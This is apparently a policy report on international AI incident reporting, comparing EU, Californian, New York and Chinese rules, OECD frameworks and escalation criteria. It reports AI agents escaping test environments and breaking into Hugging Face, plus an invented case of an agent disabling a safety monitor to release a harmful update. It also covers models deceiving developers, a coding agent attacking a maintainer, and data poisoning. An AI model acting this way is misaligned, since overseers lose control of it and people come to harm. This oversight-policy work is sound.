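| Singapore's pilot, October | Prime Minister Lawrence Wong | Share voluntary reports of failures and near misses |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six states, ten companies, four civil society groups | Strengthen early warning; study a dedicated mechanism |
| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Britain, for the G20 in 2027 | Agree on disclosure of risks and incidents |

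The leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the UN. The call asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. It leaves the collection of incident reports to governments and regional organisations, which fits a federation better than a registry. The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

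Singapore's plan is the closest to a working system. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that Wong wants to supplement safety information that now comes largely from developers, and would start with shared incident categories and secure reporting. Finland and Norway said expert talks would follow but set no timetable.

The Paris Call added companies as signatories. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the signatories, citing the Canadian prime minister's office. The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and all but France had signed the September Call at its launch. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The civil society signatories are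 LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes tangible results in incident reporting as urgent. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories promise to strengthen early warning and reporting of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control, and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could reveal incidents that a company has decided not to report.

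BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. The US Treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, but their countries are not on the Canadian list. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan as an endorser, probably by mistake. According to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, no official EU representative attended, so the regulator that had received the July notifications was absent.

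OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle send warnings to a Paris mechanism even if the US has not joined it, but the US government can restrict what they share. Until 11 October, the government blocked US developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, CNA reported.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Paris meeting that Britain would put AI at the forefront of its G20 presidency (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). Three weeks later, the UK Prime Minister's Office named the planned agreement the Manchester Compact, which would also cover human oversight, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a more useful forum than the Paris meeting if either is willing to agree.

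### The objections

Sovereignty is the objection with the most political weight. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took a milder position at the Paris meeting, favouring technical exchange but stressing that states may monitor models in different ways. These positions are a serious obstacle to a body that sets binding standards, but less of an obstacle to sharing warnings. The US plan for an incident line suggests that the United States accepts some exchange even with its main rival.

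The need for secrecy is a stronger argument against a registry than against a hub that receives only summaries. But a supplier's name and the type of fault may be enough for a skilled attacker to work out the details a summary leaves out, so the hub would still need secure channels and a short list of recipients.

Companies worry about the burden of reporting. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing, Incident Reporting, Incident Response* (2026) argues that reporting mechanisms must be "precisely scoped and tailored to specific impacts and outcomes". The Forum is an industry body, so it has an interest in narrow duties, but broad duties would also produce more reports than the people reading them could handle. However, a narrow scope can exclude near misses such as the one in the example.

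Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' letter. CNA reports that he thinks the recent incidents primarily reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI. The misconfiguration behind Anthropic's four incidents supports this view, though Anthropic also found its models reckless. Even if LeCun is right, a fault that several developers share is a good reason to circulate warnings. His view is a stronger argument against creating a special institution for loss of control, because existing cybersecurity agencies might handle misconfigured tests more cheaply.

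Some critics object that the declarations are too weak. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with the Paris text but that it would not work without regulators to follow up. EU tech chief Henna Virkkunen considers the EU AI Act sufficient to address risks from rogue AI. It may be sufficient inside the EU, but it gives a developer in Singapore or Canada no right to a warning.

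### Which existing body could host the work

The **OECD** has the most material ready. It has published shared definitions and a common reporting framework, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes as supporting both mandatory and voluntary reporting through the OECD's news-based monitor. But the OECD lacks confidential evidence from developers. Goreja reports in *Global coordination, clear standards key as AI scales* that Marko Grobelnik, Slovenia's digital champion at the Commission, complained in February 2026 that current monitoring systems offer no clear analysis of causes. The OECD is also limited by its membership, since China and seven of the 20 countries that first signed the September Call, including Singapore, are not members.

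The **UN**'s advantage is its wide membership. All 193 member states took part in its first Global Dialogue on AI in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. But the next session is in May 2027, and a forum that meets every ten months cannot handle alerts. Chatham House suggests that the UN Office on Digital and Emerging Technology could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty. The office would still need technical analysts, a secure way to receive reports and governments willing to send them. Chatham House also points to the Financial Stability Board, whose crisis arrangements could extend to financial shocks caused by AI but not to most other incidents.

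The **network of AI safety institutes**, now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has staff who can understand a technical report. Britain's institute found an incident in its own testing in August. But the network's job is to improve evaluation, and its members have no general right to receive incident reports. The US block on early access also showed that a developer's home government can easily cut off an institute's access.

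Developers already exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, including on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* states that the Forum plays no part in mandatory incident reporting. The Forum could warn its members quickly, but if it also decided which incidents governments hear about, the companies would be supervising themselves.

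The OECD could probably open a small hub soonest, with analysts on loan from the safety institutes and Singapore's pilot as a first trial. The hub would have to admit countries outside the OECD on equal terms, or they would have little reason to send their reports. China might still refuse to join a hub at an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. If so, the UN office could adopt the same categories and reporting form to keep the two sets of reports comparable.

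## Using the reports that developers already owe to governments

An international hub could start with the incident reports that governments already require from developers. The EU, China and California have such requirements, and New York's is due to begin on 1 January 2027. In July 2025, Wei and Heim counted only China and the EU as having reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. But the laws cover different events, and they give authorities limited power to send the reports abroad.

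### What developers must report

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Article 78 protects trade secrets and other confidential material | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
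| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice probably from December 2027) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | Authority of the country where it happened | As above | As above |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records requests | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
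| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same definition as California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Largely follows California's text | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China's generative AI measures (since August 2023) | Illegal content or illegal use of the service | Promptly, with no fixed number of days | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | Officials must protect state and trade secrets | Set by cybersecurity and data laws; suspension of service |

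For a hub, the most useful duty is the one in **Article 55**, because it falls on the developers whose models spread furthest. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four harms:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

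The word "indirectly" widens the definition considerably. An article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, gives the example of an AI system whose wrong medical analysis leads a doctor to harm a patient.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The deadlines come from Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them: 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for the other harms. The first report can be incomplete if the developer says that it is. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after resolving the incident.

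The five-day category is broader than the four harms in the Act, since a thief could copy a model's weights without injuring anyone or damaging anything. It also seems to fit the test breaches of July 2026. OpenAI told the Commission about a day after discovering its role, well within the limit. Anthropic took at most six days, so it may or may not have met a five-day deadline.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta has not signed it, so it owes reports under Article 55 but has not accepted the Code's deadlines. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, notes that signatories must watch the news, research papers and incident databases as well as their own logs, and give users and other companies a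 way to report incidents to them.

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information from these developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent requests about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies, and separate requests about safety and security to developers of advanced models. A hub could not compel answers itself, but it could ask the AI Office to put a question on its behalf.

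**Article 73** covers high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026, but that date comes from the original law, which has since been amended. Cooley, a law firm, reports that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring.

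Article 73 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so it may formally apply already. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, according to the table of contents on the European Commission's *Article 73* page. Until those rules apply, it is unclear who, if anyone, would have to report. A hub will probably receive few Article 73 reports before December 2027.

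The reports will go to many different authorities, because a provider must notify the authority of each member state where the incident occurred, according to Freshfields, another law firm. Taylor Wessing (2025) adds that the time limit runs from when the provider sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the harm, so a slow internal investigation can push back the deadline.

Some incidents may never reach an AI authority as AI incidents. Under Article 73(9), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73* reproduces, many providers that already report under equivalent EU laws need to report only violations of fundamental rights. If an AI system at a bank fails and cuts off customers, the financial supervisor may record an IT outage, and the hub may never learn that AI was involved.

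In the **United States**, the duties come from the states. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois all define a "critical safety incident" identically. It takes one of four forms:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
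- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer whose model weights were stolen would therefore have to report the theft to the EU within five days, but to California only if somebody was hurt. New York will require faster reports than California for incidents that qualify, with a deadline of 72 hours. FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* suggests that this deadline could put pressure on the EU to match it.

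**China's** AI rules mainly concern content. According to the Future of Life Institute, Article 14 of the 2023 measures requires providers to remove illegal content, adjust their models and report to the authorities. Separate rules on synthetic media impose a similar duty. A break-in to a company's computers by an AI agent would fit better under China's general cybersecurity rules, which since November 2025 have given most network operators four hours to report a relatively major incident.

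### The dispute over testing and internal use

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that tests in real-world conditions are not exempt. But OpenAI and Anthropic intended to test in sealed environments, and lawyers disagree about how the law applies when a model gets out of one.

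Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny reports that he considers it a stretch to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who was a lead negotiator of the Act, agree that the current rules leave out testing and want to close the gap.

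The Commission rejects this reading. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control and this affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. An unnamed official gave Euronews a narrower account, saying that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

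The Commission also argued to Tech Policy Press that the duty to manage risks runs from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). This is fairly convincing for a model that the developer later sells in Europe, but less so for one that never leaves the company, because the Act applies to general-purpose models that a provider places on the EU market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation.

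In their October 2026 Lawfare analysis, Bastians and Herbosch consider the Hugging Face breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. That breach had two features that help the Commission. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, and the agents ran on two models, only one of which Arnold and Llerena describe as unreleased. If the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the EU market, the exemption for testing before release would not cover it. A breach by an unreleased model against a company in Brazil would have neither feature.

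Even the Commission's reading leaves out most warnings. If an agent takes over a developer's internal systems but staff stop it before it reaches anyone else, the incident has not affected the EU market. OpenAI's responders dealt with such a case on 5 July, days before the agents entered Hugging Face.

Besides testing an unreleased model, a company's staff may use it for everyday work, which researchers call internal deployment. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act covers this use unless the company developed and uses the model solely for scientific research. The Act could apply, for example, because the company puts a system into service for its own use in the EU, or because people in the EU use the system's output. However, Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, suggests an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential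 to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

California's law expressly covers internal use and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from it. But the law defines reportable incidents narrowly. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach qualified, because it injured nobody and the only remaining category requires both deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents may simply have used every available means to finish the task.

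If a model escapes a test environment but hurts nobody, the escape can therefore go unreported in Europe, because the law may not cover the test, and in California, because the harm is too small. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced capabilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or exposes a safety failure. Developers could send a short notice first and details later. This proposal seems better suited to early warning, because a developer often cannot confirm that a model was deceptive until after the investigation that the report is supposed to start. It would also produce more reports, many of them about minor events.

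### What an authority may pass on

Suppose the AI Office receives a report that would help a developer in Singapore avoid the same accident. Article 78 requires the office to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to exchange such information with regulators in countries with which they have a confidentiality arrangement. The EU could therefore sign an arrangement with Singapore and send the report to its regulators.

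A hub at the OECD is in a weaker position than another country's regulator, because Article 78(5) does not mention international organisations. Unless the law changes or the developer consents, the AI Office could probably send the hub only a version of the report with the confidential parts removed. Someone would have to prepare that version, and the office has around 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express. Benifei considers this far too few for the work it already has.

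California's Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The list doesn't include foreign governments or international bodies, so a report would have to reach them through the federal government. Starting in 2027, the office must also publish yearly summaries of anonymised, combined data. These summaries could help a hub count incidents but would come too late to serve as warnings. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws, such as Illinois's, for further limiting the sharing of what companies disclose about internal use. China's published rules require reports only to domestic authorities, and any further sharing would depend on a government decision.

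Countries could remove part of the obstacle by signing a single multilateral confidentiality agreement, which Article 78(5) permits. With bilateral agreements, 20 regulators would need 190 to cover every pair. The hub could join the multilateral agreement only if the EU accepted it as equivalent to a regulator.

The simplest solution is for the developer to send the hub a copy of its report. The confidentiality rules restrict what an authority does with a company's secrets, but they do not stop the company from sharing its own. The developer would still have to leave out some details, such as users' personal data, a customer's confidential information or anything that export controls cover. It would also need a reason to share the report, since no law requires it to.

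### The two OECD frameworks

If a hub receives reports, it needs a common format. The OECD runs two reporting frameworks with similar names, and only one covers incidents.

The **common reporting framework for AI incidents** describes single events. Perset and colleagues started with 88 possible questions from four existing systems, including the OECD's portal for product recalls, and kept 29. Ten appeared in at least three of the four systems, and the other 19 filled gaps. Anyone can submit a report, including users and victims, and reports can cover hazards as well as incidents.

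Only seven of the 29 criteria are compulsory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the event, who is reporting, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the company behind it are all optional. This makes sense for members of the public, who may not know which model a product uses, but it is a serious weakness for a hub, because without these details an analyst can't easily tell whether two reports describe the same event or whether one model keeps failing in the same way.

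Another optional field covers the steps to reproduce the incident. Investigators need them, but in a hacking case they could serve as instructions for an attack. The framework specifies what data to collect but not how to design the reporting system, so a hub could keep this field confidential.

Companies use the **Hiroshima reporting framework** to describe their practices. It grew out of a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed in 2023. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, companies voluntarily fill in a questionnaire on matters such as risk assessment, information security and governance. The OECD publishes the answers and encourages companies to update them every year. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that pledged to join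 the first round in 2025.

A company could fully describe how it handles incidents in its Hiroshima report without mentioning any that occurred, and the OECD does not certify the answers. The two frameworks would be more useful together. If a company states that it isolates its test machines from the internet, and an incident report later shows that a model got out, the hub knows to question that claim.

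### One incident on three forms

An invented incident at a Californian developer can illustrate which information is kept when a report is converted. The developer's staff use an unreleased model as an agent to maintain dosing software for a hospital in Lyon. On 4 May 2027 the agent switches off a monitor that blocks untested changes and releases a faulty update. A patient receives the wrong dose and needs intensive care before staff reverse the update on 6 May. The monitor had stopped the same behaviour twice in April.

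The case is severe enough for both laws because it seriously harmed a patient's health and the developer lost control of a model in a way that caused injury. The developer could also hardly call the work a purely internal process, since it served a customer and injured the patient.

| Fact | EU report under the Code | California report | OECD form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 May | Start and end dates | Date | Date of first occurrence, optional |
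| Lyon | No separate field | No separate field | Country, optional |
| One patient seriously harmed | Harm and victims | Only in the summary | Severity and type of harm, compulsory |
| Which model | Model involved | Only in the summary | Name and version, optional |
| Agent disabled the monitor and released the update | Chain of events | Short summary | Description, compulsory |
| Activity logs | Available evidence | No separate field | Supporting material, compulsory |
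| Agent had permission to change the monitor | Root cause | No separate field | Partly, in optional questions about the model |
| Two near misses in April | Related patterns | No separate field | Separate hazard reports |
| Model was in internal use | No separate field | Yes or no | No separate field |
| No human approved the update | No separate field | No separate field | Level of autonomy, optional |
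| Other hospitals should check their doses | Recommendation to authorities | No separate field | Additional information, optional |

Only the date and the account of what happened have their own fields on all three forms, and the OECD form does not require the date. An EU report converts fairly well. The near misses and the advice to other hospitals are what another hospital most needs to know, but an analyst could easily lose them in the free text, so they would need careful handling.

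The Californian report is hard to convert to the OECD form. It contains only the date, a summary, the reasons why the incident qualifies, and whether the incident involved internal use. The OECD form also requires the severity, the type of harm and supporting material. The analyst would have to infer the first two and would have no supporting material. If the hub received only California's report, it might know that a patient was hurt but not why.

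The hub could also count the same event several times. If the developer took ten weeks to resolve it, the EU rules would produce a first report, two updates and a final report. With California's report, the hub would hold five documents about one patient. According to act legal, one would expect the Commission's template to have a clear field for the type of report.

Two changes would prevent most of this. The developer could put the same case number on every report it files about an incident. The hub could also require the date, country, AI system and company, which would raise the number of required OECD fields from 7 to 11. Perset and colleagues allow other reporting systems to add required fields, so neither change needs a new treaty. The hub could still accept incomplete reports from victims and the public, and ask the developer for the missing details.

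## Setting the threshold for an international alert

An international hub that received every incident report required by EU, Californian and Chinese rules would hold many that no other country needs. If only one city uses an AI dispatch tool that sends ambulances to the wrong addresses, the national authority can handle the case alone, even if someone dies. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that severity alone does not make an incident international. Countries need to coordinate when no single authority can see the whole incident, has the power to stop it, or can act as fast as it spreads. For example, a company in one country may train a model that runs on servers in a second country and harms people in a third.

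Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hub receives 1,000 reports a year, 20 of which need action abroad. The recipients have time to follow up 60 alerts a year and cannot tell in advance which ones matter.

| Threshold | Alerts sent | Real dangers among them | Real dangers followed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 18 | About 4 |
| Middle | 50 | 14 | 14 |
| High | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The low threshold would miss only two of the 20 real dangers if recipients followed up every alert, but they can follow up just one in five. The high threshold wastes very little of their time but misses 15 of the 20. False alerts also do harm that the table doesn't include, because each one may reveal something about a developer that did nothing wrong.

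*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response, so governments have little to copy when setting their own.

### The eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues started with 27 candidate criteria from AI law, incident databases and other industries, and kept eight. They dropped intent, for example, because investigators rarely know it at the start and other countries may need to respond either way.

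An assessor applies the criteria in order until one determines whether to **escalate** (start an international response), **alert** (send other countries information or offer support), or **discard** (take no international action).

1. **Causation.** Was an AI system part of the causal chain? The assessor also records high, medium or low confidence. A "yes" continues at any level of confidence, and a confident "no" ends the assessment. A doubtful "no" keeps the case open while someone looks for more evidence.
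2. **Scope.** Was the system used in a field that the rules exclude, such as defence? The framework itself excludes nothing.
3. **Immediate triggers.** Did an AI system give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, with no confirmation that they are contained? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct or shut down the system? Any "yes" escalates the case before anyone has confirmed harm, much as the World Health Organization requires countries to report certain diseases automatically.
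4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a cause with a recent incident or near miss? "Recent" means about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 days for a similar use or group of users, and 90 days for the same behaviour in unrelated models. If there is a match, the assessor judges the combined harm.
5. **Harm and severity.** Does the harm fall into one of ten categories, which range from physical injury to privacy and democratic norms? If it reaches level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) in any one category, the case escalates.
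6. **Spread across borders.** Has harm occurred in at least two countries? If so, the case escalates. If not, but harm is still spreading along a route that crosses borders, the case escalates when containment needs action abroad or the harm is irreversible. Otherwise it produces an alert.
7. **Irreversibility.** Does permanent harm in one country have consequences for others, even though the incident has stopped spreading? If so, the case escalates.
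8. **Near miss.** Could an averted event have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same fault affect other developers or countries? If both are true, the result is an alert. If not, the assessor discards the case.

A developer can look for shared technical causes in its own records. The hub would have to check for the other patterns, because only a body with reports from several developers can do so reliably.

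The irreversibility criterion requires a forecast. If someone plants false material in a model's training data, the developer may block the source within hours, but the model keeps what it learned until the developer retrains it, and public trust may take years to recover. Gomez and colleagues therefore score the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1, at four levels: stopping the harm, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and restoring society. If the developer cannot regain control, the later levels automatically score 1. The first assessment uses the worst score that the evidence allows, because a body that downgrades a case too early may permanently lose options.

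The border criterion has no minimum severity, so a trivial loss in two countries gets the same result as a catastrophe in one. In the invented case of the harmful software package that ran on 15 machines in four countries, none of the immediate triggers applies and the damage is far below level 4. The case still escalates if one owner in each of two countries had to pay for a clean-up, because harm has then occurred in two countries. If nobody lost anything, the same case is a near miss and produces an alert. Setting the minimum at level 3 harm (significant enough to need intervention) would fix the criterion.

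### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented cases. They chose the cases to cover different risks and edge cases, so the sample does not represent incidents in general. Five cases were escalated, two resulted in alerts and three were discarded. The table gives the deciding criterion for each case, taken from the paper's appendix.

| Case | Result | Deciding criterion |
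|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people without consent | Escalate | Spread across borders |
| Moltbook left its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate | Spread across borders |
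| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Near miss |
| Indian police stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | Causation |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | Scope |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a future school shooter | Discard | Causation |
| Russia's GRU funded an influence campaign | Escalate | Severity |
| A GRU-linked network planted false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severity |

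The assessors also varied the details of each case. If thieves had used the login tokens exposed at Moltbook, the alert would have become an escalation. Confirmed AI help with the ricin would have triggered immediate escalation.

Several of the results are troubling. The assessors discarded the military case, which they considered the most severe of the ten, because of a military exclusion that their framework does not contain. They suggest adding a way to refer such cases to another body. They also discarded the ricin plot. Nobody knew whether the accused had used AI, and under the assessors' causation rule that doubt would have kept the case open.

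The assessors decided that the coding agent's developer could still intervene, but it is hard to see how anyone could have confirmed this, because nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. Hugging Face was in a similar position on 16 July 2026, when it knew that an autonomous agent had broken in but not whose agent it was. Read literally, the immediate trigger for loss of control would have applied. An alert asking every developer to search its agents' logs for Hugging Face credentials might have led OpenAI to discover its own role before 20 July.

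The paper also rates severity inconsistently. It puts the combined harm from the Grok images at level 3 in one place and at level 4 to 5 in another. For psychological harm among chatbot users, the main text rates nothing above level 3, while the appendix gives level 4. Both cases escalate anyway because the harm crossed borders. But if the designers rate the same harm inconsistently, assessors working under time pressure probably will too. This is partly because the severity scale has no good measure of distress or humiliation and gives no extra weight to harm to children.

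The designers chose the cases, scored them and judged whether the results were right. Without independent assessors, the test cannot show how often two teams would agree. Some disagreement is likely, because human and AI ratings of severity differed in 20% of cases in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a research database of AI risks. All ten cases had already attracted attention, so the test also cannot show how many false alerts 1,000 routine reports would produce. One of the two Russian cases is part of the other.

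Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently, and they propose exercises with policymakers and developers. In a stronger test, several teams would assess the same reports, including some of routine incidents, without being told which results to expect.

### Four reasons why rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues also identify four weaknesses in existing reporting rules. They found these largely by comparing the legal texts with the ten cases, so this finding depends less on the disputed severity scores.

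**Some rules require confirmed harm.** Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, California's rule on stolen model weights applies only once somebody is hurt, and the developer may never learn that this has happened. The paper also cites the school shooting, although OpenAI had closed the attacker's account beforehand without alerting the police. The example is odd because the framework excludes it.

The EU's definition of a serious incident and California's law assess events one at a time, with no method for adding up related ones. At the peak, Grok users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. A single image might score level 2 or 3, but the harm from all of them together is much greater. The framework does add up related events, but its time limits are too short for some campaigns. Investigators linked the Russian incidents months or years after they happened, when even a 90-day window would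 have closed. Starting the window when someone discovers the link would solve this.

**Some legal terms are too vague to apply quickly.** The EU AI Act covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. To use this as a trigger for alerts, a developer would have to list the relevant obligations, decide what would breach each one, and work out how that breach would appear in its data. Regulators could agree on measurable substitutes in advance. For hiring software, one might be a large gap between the rejection rates of equally qualified men and women.

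The rules are designed for incidents that have a beginning and an end, but psychological harm from chatbots is continuous. Once someone has detected it, it is always spreading across borders, so either it would stay escalated forever, which would make escalation meaningless, or everyone would ignore it.

### Alerting on change instead of existence

For continuous harms, Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing an approach from finance. Banks expect some fraud every week, and supervisors step in when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. AI developers would first have to agree on what to count, because OpenAI measures risk factors for mental illness while Anthropic measures "disempowerment", and nobody can compare the two. They would then have to measure continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Finally, developers and regulators would set a baseline and decide how large a change should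 trigger an alert.

In this invented example, a developer counts the users whose conversations show signs of a mental health crisis. Over the first eight weeks, the average is 700 per million users. The hub issues an alert if the rate is more than 20% above this baseline (840) for two weeks in a row, or more than 50% above it (1,050) in any week.

| Week | Users, millions | Users flagged | Flagged per million | Change from baseline | Result |
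|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8, average | 50 | 35,000 | 700 | – | Baseline |
| 9 | 50 | 36,000 | 720 | +3% | No action |
| 10 | 50 | 43,000 | 860 | +23% | Watch |
| 11 | 60 | 47,400 | 790 | +13% | No action |
| 12 | 60 | 52,800 | 880 | +26% | Watch |
| 13 | 60 | 55,800 | 930 | +33% | Alert |

In week 11 the number of flagged users rises by 4,400 but the rate falls, because the service has gained ten million users. An alert based on the raw count would have been misleading. Waiting for a second high week avoids an alert over the brief rise in week 10, but delays the real alert by a week.

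The method has weaknesses. A stable rate may still be unacceptable. The baseline here means 35,000 people a week, and governments would have to decide separately whether to tolerate that. The method can also miss slow growth. If the developer recalculates the baseline every quarter and the rate rises by 5% each time, the rate will be 80% higher after three years without triggering an alert, so the hub should keep the original baseline for comparison. The developer could also change the count by adjusting the software that flags conversations. To distinguish this from a real change, the developer could run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a few weeks.

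### Numerical thresholds in EU finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes banks and other financial firms report major computer incidents. The criteria are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). Gomez and colleagues list several of the thresholds:

- more than 10% of clients affected, or more than 100,000 clients
- a duration of more than 24 hours
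- effects in at least two EU member states
- an economic impact above €100,000.

According to *Incident classification*, an online guide to the regulation, an incident is major only if it affects a critical service and also either crosses at least two thresholds or involves malicious access that could lead to data losses. Suppose an AI fault locks 120,000 customers in one country out of a bank's payment service for an hour and costs €40,000. It is not major, because it crosses only the client threshold. If some of the customers were in a second member state, the incident would cross a second threshold and be major.

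DORA also requires firms to check every month for smaller incidents with the same apparent cause. If these would together count as major over six months, the firm must treat them as one major incident. An AI hub could copy both rules. The six-month window would catch more slow patterns than the framework's 30 to 90 days, and requiring two thresholds would keep a trivial loss in two countries from causing an escalation.

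The numerical thresholds are harder to copy. A bank can count its clients, but a developer often cannot count the people who use its model through another company's product, and nobody can count everyone who runs a model with published weights. A loss of €100,000 also seems too small to justify an international response, and distress or damage to elections has no obvious monetary value.

### Incidents with no single faulty system

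Current rules have trouble with harm that arises from interactions between AI systems. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidelines on reporting high-risk incidents for assuming that one system fails on one occasion. Interacting systems can cause harm even when each may have worked as its owner intended. In Germany's fuel market, pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any agreement between the sellers. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems responded to each other's trades and shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes.

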